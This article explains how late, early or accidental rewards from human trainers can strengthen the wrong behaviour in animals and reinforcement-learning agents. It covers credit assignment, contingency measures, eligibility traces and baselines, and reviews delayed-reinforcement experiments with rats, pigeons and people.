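# Mistimed Human Rewards and the Wrong Behaviours They Teach

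## How a trainer's reward can land on the wrong behaviour

People train animals and artificial agents by rewarding them while they act. A dog owner gives the dog a biscuit when it sits, and a person at a screen presses a key marked "good" when a program does something useful. The reward takes a moment to arrive, and by then the learner may be doing something else. If the reward strengthens this later behaviour, the trainer has taught it by mistake.

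A trainer might want a simulated robot to turn left at the end of a corridor. The robot turns left and the trainer promptly presses "good", but the press registers half a second later, when the robot has already begun to reverse. A simple learning program credits the press to whatever movement is under way. The robot therefore becomes more likely to reverse just after the corner, but no more likely to turn left when it reaches the corner.

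In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe teaching a wheeled humanoid robot called Nexi with two buttons that gave rewards of +1 and −1. After each change of action there was a lag before the robot visibly moved, and a press during that lag could be credited to the wrong action. They made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds, which gave the trainer time to respond to a movement they could see. Nearly all the failed sessions involved a mismatch between what the robot was doing and what the trainer believed it was doing, but the most common cause was the cameras losing track of the object the robot was supposed to respond to, rather than the lag. Knox was the only trainer, so the case shows that mistimed rewards happen but not how often.

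### Learning from consequences

Operant learning is a change in an animal's behaviour caused by the consequences of that behaviour. For example, a rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press it more. Psychologists call a consequence that strengthens behaviour a reinforcer. Johansen, Killeen and colleagues (2009), in *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD*, stress that a reinforcer is defined by its effect on later behaviour, so the trainer's intentions are irrelevant. On their account, a reward strengthens whatever state the animal is in when the reward arrives. The longer the delay, the more likely the animal is to have moved on to something else, which the reward then strengthens instead.

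Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs on a similar plan. In the standard description, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, a program (the agent) observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the total reward it can expect goes up. Distant rewards usually count for less: for each step of waiting, the program multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total from time t onwards, known as the return, is then

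r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With γ at 0 only the immediate reward matters, and with γ near 1 the program looks far ahead.

A trainer's press is evaluative feedback, which grades a behaviour without showing what would have been better. Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier behaviour the reward should strengthen. In the corridor, the left turn was the target behaviour, the one the trainer meant to reward. Reversing was a spurious behaviour, which gained strength although it had not earned the reward and the trainer did not want to encourage it. Pignatelli and colleagues note that most credit-assignment methods rely on recency, so actions gain strength simply for being close to a reward.

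### Closeness in time and dependence

Recency is a sensible guide because causes often occur close to their effects, but it tracks only contiguity, the closeness in time between a behaviour and a reward. It does not track contingency, which means that the reward is likelier if the behaviour occurs than if it does not. Both matter to animals. *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026) reports broad agreement among researchers that conditioning emerges sooner when the reward follows closely, and succeeds better when the reward comes reliably with the behaviour and does not come without it.

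Two levers are enough to separate contingency from contiguity. In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, hungry rats could press either of two levers at any time. Each press on the active lever earned one food pellet, immediately or after a delay, and the inactive lever did nothing. A delayed pellet is contingent on the active-lever press but not contiguous with it. If a rat happens to press the inactive lever just before that pellet drops, the pellet is contiguous with a press that did not earn it.

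Psychologists often express contingency as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(reward | behaviour) − P(reward | no behaviour)

If food arrives in 60% of the ten-second periods in which a rat presses and in 10% of those in which it does not, ΔP is the difference, 0.5. If food is equally likely either way, ΔP is zero, however often a press and a pellet coincide. Gallistel, Craig and Shahan (2013) object in *Temporal contingency* that a rat free to press at any time has no natural trials, so nobody can count the occasions on which it did not press, and ΔP depends on how the experimenter divides up the session. They propose a measure based on uncertainty about when the next reward will come. H_b is that uncertainty for an observer who knows only how often rewards come, and H_r is the uncertainty for one who also knows when the behaviour occurred. Contingency is (H_b − H_r)/H_b, the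 share of the uncertainty that knowledge of the behaviour removes. It runs from 0, when the behaviour does not help predict the reward, to 1, when it predicts its exact time.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in 1948 that calling a reward contingent on a response "may mean nothing more than that it follows the response". If only order and closeness in time matter, a reward will strengthen any behaviour that happens to come just before it. A learner sensitive to contingency is partly protected from such coincidences, because it can also register the times when the reward came without the behaviour.

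Gallistel and colleagues cite an experiment by Robert Rescorla as evidence for contingency. Two groups of rats received shocks at the same rate during a two-minute signal, and one group also received them at that rate between signals. The pairing of signal and shock was identical, but only the rats whose shocks were confined to the signal learned to respond to it. The experiment tested signals, so it does not settle what happens with behaviour and rewards. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* also raises the possibility that contingency is itself a tally of many contiguities, added up over a longer period, which would bring the contingency and contiguity views closer together.

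Even a learner that tracks contingency could still credit the wrong behaviour in the corridor. If the robot reverses after every left turn and at no other time, "good" is more likely when it reverses than when it does not, and ΔP is as high for reversing as for turning. The learner could tell which of the two the trainer liked only if the robot sometimes turned left without reversing, or reversed without turning left.

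### Errors of timing and errors of judgement

Late feedback is the obvious error, and it matters more the faster the learner acts. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), people trained programs on two tasks with TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's feedback. In the puzzle game Tetris, the program acted less than once a second, and trainers could easily grade each move. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a new action began about every 150 milliseconds. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) puts the usual human feedback delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. At Mountain Car's pace, one to five more actions can begin before the feedback arrives.

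A constant delay would do little harm, because a program could subtract it. *GUIDE* (2024), a system whose trainers rate behaviour continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale, assumes the delay is constant, though it acknowledges that earlier studies disagree about its length. Delays are probably less regular when people must decide when to act. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) studies experts who take over the controls when a machine errs. It models attentive experts as stepping in promptly and distracted ones as reacting only to critical errors or not at all.

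Feedback can also come too early. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) gives the examples of a child walking towards a dangerous street and a dog inching towards a steak. Most people would shout before either had done anything wrong, so a shout meant for the next action would arrive during the current one. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) found that people training a simulated robot used rewards to guide its next actions as well as to grade its past ones. In the corridor, an eager trainer might press "good" while the robot is still rolling forward, because it looks ready to turn. Shifting the press back by half a second, the usual remedy for late feedback, would move it further from the turn. Knox and colleagues instead had their robot announce its next action aloud and gave the trainer a second pair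 of buttons for grading the announcement, though they had not yet compared training with and without the extra buttons.

Even when a trainer presses the button at the right time, the learner may credit the reward to too many actions. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) observe in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that human feedback may refer to a single state or to a whole sequence, and the learner cannot tell which from the press alone. If the trainer rewards a left turn, a program that spreads every "good" over the last three seconds will also strengthen the approach before the turn and the reverse after it. Over many presses, actions that only sometimes occur near the turn should gain less than the turn does, but one that always accompanies it will gain steadily. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* lets the trainer choose how far back each piece of feedback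 reaches, because trainers do not always want to influence a long history of actions. Knox and Stone's program instead assumes that each press is aimed at one action, and divides the credit among recent actions according to how likely each is to be the target. They concede that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect the damage to be small.

In the remaining kind of timing error, the reward isn't meant for any particular behaviour. A trainer might press the reward key by accident, or give treats on a schedule, as Skinner did when he fed pigeons at fixed intervals regardless of what they were doing. If the reward strengthens a behaviour it followed only by chance, psychologists call this adventitious reinforcement. They call the behaviour superstitious if it then persists as if it produced the reward. A program can't fix this error by correcting for delay, because there is no right moment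 to move the reward to.

All of these differ from the mistake of a trainer who wrongly believes that the robot should turn right and presses "bad" the instant it turns left. That feedback reaches the action the trainer meant to judge, but the judgement is wrong. Designers can handle such mistakes fairly simply when they are random. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method called Advise, which assumes that the trainer is right with some probability C. Suppose C is 0.8 and the program starts with even odds on whether turning left is correct. If the trainer's mistakes are independent of one another, one "good" raises the odds to 4 to 1, a second to 16 to 1 and a third to 64 to 1.

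Repetition may not correct a timing error. If the robot always reverses after turning left, and the trainer's press for the turn always comes late and rewards the reverse instead, a hundred correct judgements strengthen reversing a hundred times. A late "good" for the turn and a misguided "good" for the reverse leave the same entry in the program's log, so an investigator has to know what the trainer was looking at to tell them apart.

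### How this differs from delayed reward

Reinforcement learning has a much older problem with delay, in which the environment gives a reward long after the action that made it possible. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of an agent that must pick up a key long before it reaches the door that the key opens. The agent gets the reward at the door, but it needed the key to get there. This link between action and reward is part of the environment, so the agent can discover it by trial and error, because the door stays shut whenever it leaves the key behind. The steps in between deserve some credit too, since the agent had to walk to the door.

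Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer removes this problem. The trainer has already considered where an action will lead, so the press is a complete verdict on something that happened moments ago, and the agent only has to search through a second of behaviour instead of its entire past. They are right that this search is far easier, but the press records only the verdict and its time of arrival, not which moment the trainer judged. If the agent began reversing between that moment and the press, the reversing did not help to bring about the "good" in the way that walking to a door helps to open it. A method that passes credit back through every intervening step would still reward the reversing. The agent can try to infer the judged moment from typical reaction times, or from what many presses have in common, but it can't find that moment by observing the corridor.

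Laboratory studies of delayed food are an intermediate case. A rat whose pellet comes late is much like the robot, since it also has to ignore whatever it did in the meantime. But the apparatus rewards a definite lever press, after a delay the experimenter has set.

Current robot-training systems can suffer at once from mistimed human signals and from rewards passed back too generously to earlier steps. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes how, when a robot blunders and a person takes over and completes the task, the success can raise the program's estimate of the earlier blunder. The reward is real and correctly timed, but the program passes too much of it back. *GAINS* (2026) works with a rule that deducts a point for the step immediately before a person intervenes. People intervene at different times in similar situations, because of reaction delays and differences of opinion, so the deduction can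 fall on a step after the actual mistake.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a given learning rule, with a given delay, must strengthen spurious behaviour, though real learners may not follow that rule. Experiments provide the best evidence of cause because they can change the timing of a reward while keeping everything else constant. Their weakness is that the experimenter chooses the delays and tasks. Measuring the delays and anticipations that people actually produce requires observing trainers at work, but this doesn't show what a learner would learn from their feedback. Deployed systems can show whether mistimed rewards matter outside the laboratory, but they seldom record which moment a user had in mind, so it is very hard to tell a mistimed reward from a mistaken one.

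## What learning rules predict when rewards come late or by accident

### Late praise and a habitual sequence

How much harm a late reward does depends largely on what the learner usually does while the reward is on its way. Suppose an agent acts five times a second and a trainer praises it every time it does action X. The praise takes 0.6 seconds to arrive, so it always comes three steps late. At every step the agent does X with probability 0.2, whatever it did before. It does another action, Y, with probability 0.8 three steps after X and with probability 0.2 three steps after anything else.

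Suppose the agent is praised for each X three steps late, and the learner credits the praise to the action under way when it arrives. The learner values each action by the fraction of its occurrences that coincide with praise. In 100 steps the agent does X about 20 times, so about 20 pieces of praise arrive. The agent is doing Y when 16 of them arrive and X when the other 4 do. It also does Y another 16 times without praise. The learner therefore values Y at 16/32, or 0.5, X at 4/20, or 0.2, and every other action at 0. If it had credited each piece of praise to the action three steps earlier, it would have valued X at 1 and every other action at 0.

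More training brings the learner's estimate closer to the wrong value, 0.5. The estimate will typically be within 0.05 of that value after 100 Ys, and within 0.005 after 10,000. More data doesn't remove this kind of error, which statisticians call a bias.

Without the habit, each action is independent of the earlier ones. Praise still arrives on a fifth of the steps, but at the same rate whatever the agent is doing, so every action has a true value of 0.2. The misplaced credit is now just noise. In a short run some action will collect more than its share by chance, but the differences shrink as the data accumulate. The typical error is 0.08 after 25 occurrences of an action and 0.008 after 2,500. With enough data, the learner favours no action, including X, the one the trainer meant to praise.

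Y keeps its undeserved value of 0.5 only if it goes on following X as before. If the learner also begins to do Y at other times, praise will accompany a smaller share of the Ys and the value will fall. Reversing would keep its value, for example, if the robot in the corridor could hardly do anything else after a turn.

### How accident picks a winner

Noise can become a lasting error if the learner acts on it, because each reward then changes which actions the learner is likely to be taking when the next reward comes. One example is a rule called linear reward-inaction, versions of which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore trace to mathematical psychology in *Reinforcement Learning*. The learner gives each action a probability of being chosen. When an action with probability p brings a reward, p rises by α(1−p), where α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the other actions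 shrink by the fraction α. When no reward comes, the probabilities stay the same.

Imagine four equally likely actions, a step size of 0.2, and a trainer who rewards the agent at every step regardless of what it does. One possible run begins like this:

| Step | Action taken | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | A | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
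| 2 | A | 0.520 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 3 | B | 0.416 | 0.328 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 4 | A | 0.533 | 0.262 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 5 | A | 0.626 | 0.210 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

After five rewards, A is more than seven times as likely as C or D, although any of them would have earned the same rewards.

Nothing in the rule pulls the agent towards A. With probability p an action occurs and gains α(1−p), and with probability 1−p something else occurs and the action loses αp. Its expected change is

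p·α(1−p) − (1−p)·αp = 0

Yet every reward moves the probabilities unless they are already at 0 or 1, so those are the only values where they can settle. An action's average probability over many runs stays at its starting value, so an action that starts at 0.25 ends at 1 in a quarter of the runs and at 0 in the rest. The chance that an action takes over completely therefore equals its starting probability.

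A smaller step size only delays this. The product p(1−p), which is zero when the agent always chooses the same action, shrinks on average by a factor of 1−α² with each reward. It halves in about 17 rewards when α is 0.2, and in about 69 when α is 0.1. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a small α can make the chance of ending on the wrong action as low as one likes, but this holds only when one action succeeds more often than the others. When the rewards are unrelated to the behaviour, no action is right, and the agent is as certain to settle on one with a small α as with a large one.

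If the trainer gives rewards at random moments instead of at every step, the same calculation applies to each reward, but lock-in takes longer. The calculation also applies to the late praise for X, once the habit is gone. Praise that arrives now depends on what the agent did three steps ago and is unrelated to the present action, so the expected change is again zero. X takes over in only a fifth of the runs, in line with its starting probability of 0.2. In the others it dies out, and the praise stops with it. If the praise had been prompt, every reward would have raised the probability of X, so X would have taken over in every run.

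*Superstition in the Network* (2019) describes what looks like such an accident in a much more complex learner. In a video game built to mislead agents, the player could invest with a banker and collect a payout later. An agent learned to invest, then run to a particular spot and wait there for the money. When the researchers repeated the training, the agent learned the same routine with a different spot. This suggests that the agent settled on each spot by chance, since it should have chosen the same one both times if something about the game favoured it, though two runs are not many.

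### Baselines, averages and exploration

One remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards, from each reward and let only the difference change behaviour. If every step brings a reward of 1, the average soon approaches 1, so the difference approaches 0 and further rewards barely strengthen any action. With a baseline that starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way to each new reward, the eleventh reward has only about 35% of the effect of the first. Early coincidences still affect behaviour, but the agent no longer ends up with a single action.

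The choice of baseline matters even when one action is truly better. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave a program two options, worth 1 and 0, and set the baseline at −1. Measured against that baseline, both options counted as successes, worth 2 and 1. The program used natural policy gradient, which makes larger adjustments for actions it rarely takes. In 100 runs of 200 steps, it settled on the worthless option in 5%, 14% or 22% of cases, depending on the step size, and most often with the largest. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour, because the program becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents it here, since both outcomes then push the program towards the better option.

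They found a similar pattern in a simulated maze of four rooms, where the program with the lowest baseline got stuck and reached none of the goals. The usual baseline is the value function, the reward the learner expects from its present behaviour. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this baseline can ensure that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* assumes that human trainers subtract the baseline themselves, so that "good" means better than the agent's usual behaviour and praise tapers off as the agent improves.

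A baseline is less effective against rewards that arrive at random. If accidental rewards of 1 fall on half the steps, their average is 0.5, and the reward minus the baseline is always +0.5 or −0.5. The agent's probabilities therefore keep changing at random, though more slowly than without the baseline.

Averaging deals better with random rewards. A learner can choose between actions by the average reward that has followed each one. A hundredth reward for A then leaves its average at 1, no higher than that of an action with a single reward, whereas reward-inaction would have made A still more likely. Programmers can also average over more experience before each change to the program. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes game-playing agents that earned rewards and penalties for things other players had done, which made them prone to superstition.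 The developers therefore increased the amount of play behind each update, but they do not report how much superstition remained.

Averages still fail if the learner starts every average at zero and is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest average. The first action that happens to bring a reward then has a positive average, and all the others stay at zero because the learner never tries them again. It keeps repeating that action even if the rewards stop, because one reward in 10,000 attempts still gives an average of 0.0001, which is above zero.

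Kaelbling and colleagues describe two common ways to keep an agent from getting stuck on one action. One is to start with averages that are too high. If each action starts at 2, and the learner counts that as one observation, a reward of 1 lowers A's average to 1.5 and the agent switches to B, which is still at 2. The other is to act at random some of the time. If an agent with four actions picks at random on a tenth of its steps, it tries each neglected action about once in 40 steps, or every eight seconds at five actions a second. Chung and colleagues prove that exploration keeps natural policy gradient from getting stuck with any fixed baseline, provided that the program corrects for the extra sampling and that no action's probability falls as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far.

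Exploration can also reveal things that no analysis of past behaviour could. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, constructs a case with a hidden condition that is on half the time. The agent happens to take action 1 whenever the condition is on and action 0 whenever it is off, and it always gets a reward. Either action 1 always works and action 0 works only when the condition is off, or action 0 always works and action 1 works only when the condition is on. The records would be identical in both cases, so they cannot show even which action is better. An agent that sometimes chose without regard to the condition would soon see one of the two actions fail.

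None of this removes the bias in the example of X and Y. The learner got its value of 0.5 for Y by averaging. Subtracting the overall average of 0.2 leaves Y at +0.3, X at 0 and everything else at −0.2, so Y still ranks highest. Acting at random would help by breaking up the habit, but it would only turn the error into noise. To find out that the trainer likes X, the learner has to link rewards to earlier actions.

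### Eligibility traces

The standard way to look back is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent behaviour that lets a later reward act on it. The learner keeps a number e for each action. At every step it multiplies all these numbers by a decay factor λ between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to the number for the action just taken:

e ← λ·e + 1 for the action just taken, and e ← λ·e for the others

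When a reward r arrives, the strength of each action changes by α·r·e. An action taken once, k steps ago, therefore receives credit proportional to λᵏ.

Suppose an agent does X, then P, then Q, then Y, and praise for X arrives during Y. If credit shrinks by a factor of λ = 0.7 with each step back in time, Y gets a credit of 1, Q gets 0.7, P gets 0.49 and X gets 0.343. X earned the praise but receives less credit than the three actions that followed it. A slower decay narrows the gap between X and Y, but it also gives more credit to irrelevant actions before X. After a long stretch of activity, X's share of the total credit is (1−λ)λ³, which peaks at about 10.5% when λ is 0.75. With a three-step delay, therefore, about nine tenths or more of the credit goes to the wrong steps, whatever the decay rate.

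A trace can nevertheless get the right answer in the end, because X is in the right place every time while the actions around it vary. In the example of X and Y, the average credit for each occurrence works out as

X: 0.2/(1−λ) + 0.8λ³

Y: 0.2/(1−λ) + 0.3 − 0.2λ³

The first term is background credit, which any action would get from praise that arrives at random. X gets more than this because praise always arrives three steps after it. Y gains 0.3 because praise coincides with it half the time instead of a fifth. It also loses a little because an agent doing Y cannot earn praise for X at the same time.

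X exceeds Y only if λ³ is greater than 0.3, which requires a λ above about 0.67. With λ at 0.5, X gets 0.50 and Y gets 0.68. With λ at 0.7, X gets 0.94 and Y gets 0.90, so the trainer has taught the wrong action almost as strongly as the right one. Without the habit, X exceeds Y at any λ above zero. Traces can thus identify the action the trainer meant to reward fairly easily from noisy credit, but they need a long memory to overcome a strong habit, and a longer memory also adds more background credit and noise.

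Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, tested a different shape of trace. They pass the record of each event through a chain of n stages, so that its weight first rises and then falls. After a time t the weight is proportional to

t^(n−1) · e^(−ct)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Setting c to (n−1)/T places the peak at the expected delay T. A single stage gives the ordinary fading trace, and more stages make the peak narrower.

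Their simulated networks received a new input every 200 milliseconds and the correction for it seconds later. Networks with ordinary traces learned to recognise handwritten digits with delays of up to two seconds, or ten images, but failed at four seconds or more. Longer chains kept accuracy high at delays of up to ten seconds. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset made up of photographs, ordinary traces did worse at every delay tested. In a version of the video game Space Invaders, even the best chain scored at most half as much as a network with a perfect memory of the right moment.

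Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues suggest that blending neighbouring moments is especially harmful when successive events depend on one another, as they do in a game. We would expect this from the example of X and Y. But their comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the game is also a harder task, and the results with photographs suggest that noise alone can be harmful.

A peaked trace needs a good estimate of the delay, and a narrow peak would often miss the rewarded action if the trainer's reaction time varied. TAMER allows for this variation by dividing credit among recent actions. Traces of any kind can also bridge only limited delays. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) considers several alternatives that use fewer resources than storing the whole history, including a recent method built on traces, and finds none that bridges longer delays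 than storing the whole history does.

Zhang describes methods for training language models that ignore timing and give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same credit for the final result. This works tolerably for short answers, but when a model works through dozens of turns with software tools, one bad step near the start can lead to the same penalty for all the sound steps after it.

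### Which rule does a learner follow?

Each of these results holds for a particular rule, and other plausible rules produce different results. Staddon and Zhang (1989), in *Response Selection in Operant Learning*, modelled an animal as a set of competing activities. Each has a strength, and the strongest one occurs. At every step, each activity keeps a fraction *a* of its strength and receives a random nudge. A reward increases each activity's strength by a fraction *b* of its current value, so the strongest gains the most.

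Staddon and Zhang simulated an animal with four identical activities and rewarded it at every step, whatever it did. One activity would dominate for hundreds of steps before another replaced it, but over a long enough run none was favoured. Someone who watched only briefly could not tell this temporary dominance from the permanent dominance that reward-inaction produces. When rewards came on only half the steps, the periods of dominance were much shorter. Staddon and Zhang therefore doubted Skinner's explanation of superstition in pigeons, which relies on repeated coincidences between behaviour and food, because the birds in such experiments were fed only now and then.

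The same model can strengthen a spurious behaviour that never coincides with a reward. Animal trainers had taught a raccoon to put a wooden egg on a chute for food, but after a while it began "washing" the egg between its paws instead. Staddon and Zhang modelled the instinctive activity as fading very slowly (a = 0.95, b = 0.04) and the rewarded one as fading faster but getting a bigger boost from reward (a = 0.45, b = 0.2). On a rewarded step, before the random nudge, the instinctive activity keeps 99% of its strength and the rewarded one only 65%. When every occurrence of the rewarded activity earned a reward, that activity led at first, but the instinctive one eventually took over. If real animals work like this, a trainer with perfect timing could still end up with the wrong behaviour.

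Researchers also disagree about how animals remember what they have just done. In *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement*, Killeen fitted learning data with a fading memory of recent behaviour, similar to an ordinary eligibility trace. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues cite experiments in which connections between brain cells changed most when a signal arrived after a specific delay, about 120 milliseconds in one brain region and two seconds in another. These results fit a peaked trace better. Other theorists reject fading traces and hold that the speed of learning depends on the delay relative to the time between rewards.

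An animal can make frequent mistakes even when it follows a good learning rule. *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009) presents a model in which natural selection favours animals that often see causes where there are none, as long as the occasional correct guess brings a large enough benefit. For example, a response that takes 1 unit of effort and brings 30 units of benefit when it works is worth making even if it works only one time in twenty.

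The programmers of an artificial agent know its learning rule, but they can't always predict what the agent will learn. Chung and colleagues could prove their results only for single choices, and had to rely on experiments for sequences of actions. In a large neural network, a reward for one action also changes how the network behaves in situations it treats as similar, so credit can spread to behaviour far from the reward in time. Pignatelli and colleagues also observe that researchers have yet to agree on a mathematical definition of the credit an action deserves.

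## Laboratory experiments that delay the reward

Rats, pigeons and people can learn to do something for a reward that arrives 10 seconds or more later, even without a signal during the delay. The late reward can also strengthen other behaviour that occurs in the meantime. Researchers have found both effects hard to measure because delaying a reward usually changes more than its timing.

### Changing the delay and nothing else

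*Response acquisition with delayed reinforcement in the presence of an irrelevant operandum* (Williams, 1996) describes two weaknesses of early experiments. In many, a response immediately produced a signal, such as a light, that reliably came before the food. The animals may have learned because the signal itself acted as an immediate reward. In others, the animals had already learned to respond for immediate food, so the experiment could show only whether a delay disrupted an old habit. To find out whether a delayed reward can teach new behaviour, experimenters need untrained animals and an unsignalled delay.

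They also have to decide what happens if the animal responds again during the delay. Lattal's review *Delayed Reinforcement of Operant Behavior* (2010) distinguishes the delay an experimenter programs from the delay an animal obtains. Suppose the programmed delay is 10 seconds, and a rat presses a lever, presses it again 7 seconds later and then stops:

| Type of delay | Effect of the second press | Food arrives at | Time since the latest press |
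|---|---|---|---|
| Nonresetting | None | 10 s | 3 s |
| Resetting | Starts the delay again | 17 s | 10 s |
| Stacked | Starts another delay alongside the first | 10 s and 17 s | 3 s and 10 s |

With a nonresetting delay, a busy rat hardly experiences the delay that the experimenter chose. If it presses at random, at an average of r presses a second, and the programmed delay is D seconds, the average time between its latest press and the food is

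(1 − e^(−rD)) / r

A rat that presses six times a minute (r = 0.1) obtains an average delay of 6.3 seconds when the programmed delay, D, is 10 seconds, and 9.5 seconds when D is 30. Tripling the programmed delay therefore lengthens the obtained delay by only half. Plotting this rat's pressing against the programmed delay would make the delay gradient, the curve that shows how responding weakens as the delay grows, look too shallow.

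A resetting delay avoids this problem, because food can never come less than D seconds after a press, but it also penalises pressing. A rat that presses at random, at an average rate of r presses per second, gets food on average once every e^(rD)/r seconds. With a 30-second delay, that is about every 201 seconds at six presses a minute and about every 90 seconds at three, so pressing half as often more than doubles the food. A low rate of pressing may therefore mean that the rat has learned the rule well.

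Longer delays tend to make rewards rarer. If a rat presses a lever less with a 30-second delay than with none, the cause may be either the delay or the lower rate of food. To keep the rate steady, experimenters can shorten another part of the wait between rewards. They can also give each learner a "yoked" partner, which receives rewards at the same moments as the learner, regardless of its own behaviour. If the learner acquires the behaviour and the partner does not, the rewards alone cannot be responsible.

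### Learning across an unmarked wait

According to Williams, Lattal and Gleeson (1990) met most of these requirements. They taught rats and pigeons to eat from a feeder, but did not teach them the response that would produce food. Each response then started an unsignalled delay before food arrived, and responding again during the delay restarted it. The delay ranged from 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the experiment. Both species learned to respond.

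Lattal and Gleeson checked several other explanations. Animals that had the same apparatus but got no food rarely responded, so time in the chamber alone could not explain the responding. The resetting delay kept food from arriving by chance just after a response. This ruled out accidental reinforcement of the response itself, but not of whatever else the animal was doing when the food came. They also concluded that food had not merely provoked the responses. However, the apparatus clicked at every response, and the click could have acted as an immediate signal. Critchfield and Lattal (1993) therefore had rats break a light beam near the back wall of the chamber, and Williams counts their experiment among those in which animals learned without an immediate signal.

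Williams also describes an experiment by Wilkenfield and colleagues (1992) that compared the three types of delay directly. Rats had two bars, one of which produced food after 0, 4, 8 or 16 seconds, or after 32 seconds for some rats with resetting delays. All the rats that could earn food learned, but only those with resetting delays of 16 or 32 seconds learned significantly more slowly than rats that got food immediately. With the other types of delay, food could arrive sooner after a press than the programmed delay. Williams adds that a resetting delay rewards pausing, which may also have slowed some of the rats.

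A lever that never produces food tests credit assignment better than the rate of pressing does. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* compared delays of 0, 10 and 20 seconds, using eight rats with intact brains for each delay. Longer delays slowed learning and lowered the final rate of pressing, but every group came to press the active lever more than the inactive one. Delay also slightly increased pressing on the inactive lever, though the increase was clear only at 10 seconds. If misplaced credit had simply grown with the delay, this increase should have been at least as clear at 20 seconds. Much of the misplaced credit may also have gone to behaviour that neither lever recorded.

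People can also learn this way, though less reliably than one might expect. Okouchi (2009), in *Response Acquisition by Humans with Delayed Reinforcement*, showed undergraduates eight white circles on a touch screen. Touching the upper-left circle and then the bottom-left one started an unsignalled, resetting delay of 0, 10 or 30 seconds before they earned a point. Students whose points were delayed made this sequence more often than they did without points, but less often as the delay grew. Yoked students, who received points regardless of what they touched, did not learn it.

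Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* describes an experiment in which ten people worked for points in a single 75-minute session, with a resetting delay of 10 or 20 seconds, and had to describe what they thought earned the points. Only a minority clearly learned. All ten responded inefficiently and described rules that did not exist. Those who learned were more likely to state the real rule, but some of them never mentioned the delay.

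Johansen and colleagues suggest that people can learn from rewards that come long after the usual few seconds by putting the connection between action and reward into words. A child might remember, for example, that homework earned a smile from the teacher last time. The ten people's false descriptions suggest that people can also preserve a mistake by putting it into words, though the experiment does not show whether a false rule caused the inefficient responses or was made up afterwards to explain them.

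*A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses* (Hirata, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which people make another choice after earning a reward but before receiving it. In some trials, people chose between pictures C and D, and neither brought an immediate reward. Choosing C brought a reward in a later trial, whether they then picked E or F. Someone who credited the reward to their latest choice would wrongly come to favour E or F. People responded to the task differently, so an average over everyone could hide some who credited the wrong choice.

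### Where the misplaced credit goes

With a single lever, an experimenter can see that a delay weakens pressing but not what the rat does instead. Escobar and Bruner (2007), in *Response Induction During the Acquisition and Maintenance of Lever Pressing*, gave rats seven identical levers side by side, and only the middle one produced food. After a random interval, the next press on the middle lever started a fixed delay that ended with food. The random interval and the delay together averaged about 32 seconds, so rats with longer delays had shorter random intervals. This kept the rate of food roughly the same across seven conditions, each with three rats.

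The rats pressed the middle lever less as the delay grew. Their presses converged on that lever when the delay was 0 or 2 seconds, but spread across all seven levers when it was 16 or 32 seconds. Food was about equally frequent in every condition, so how often the rats got food is unlikely to explain the spread.

The rats seldom pressed any lever during the delay, so their presses on the wrong levers did not usually come just before food. If food strengthened only what the rat was doing when it arrived, it would strengthen waiting or sniffing at the feeder rather than presses on the wrong levers. Escobar and Bruner instead describe the spread as response induction, in which rewarding one response also strengthens similar ones. Pressing a neighbouring lever is almost the same movement as pressing the middle one, and a late reward seems to leave the rat less certain which press mattered.

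An ordinary eligibility trace does not fully explain the wider spread. A longer delay reduces the credit for a press on the middle lever and for a press two seconds earlier by the same proportion, so the trace predicts weaker pressing more directly than a wider spread. A memory that becomes less precise with time would fit the spread better. Alternatively, a weakly learned response may leave more room for presses with other causes.

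Each rat also developed its own repetitive pattern of presses on the middle lever and the others. Such a pattern can persist because it includes the press that produces food. A rat that always presses lever two and then the middle lever earns food as reliably as one that presses only the middle lever, so it never learns that lever two is useless. With three rats in each condition, the experiment can show that such patterns occur, but not how common they are.

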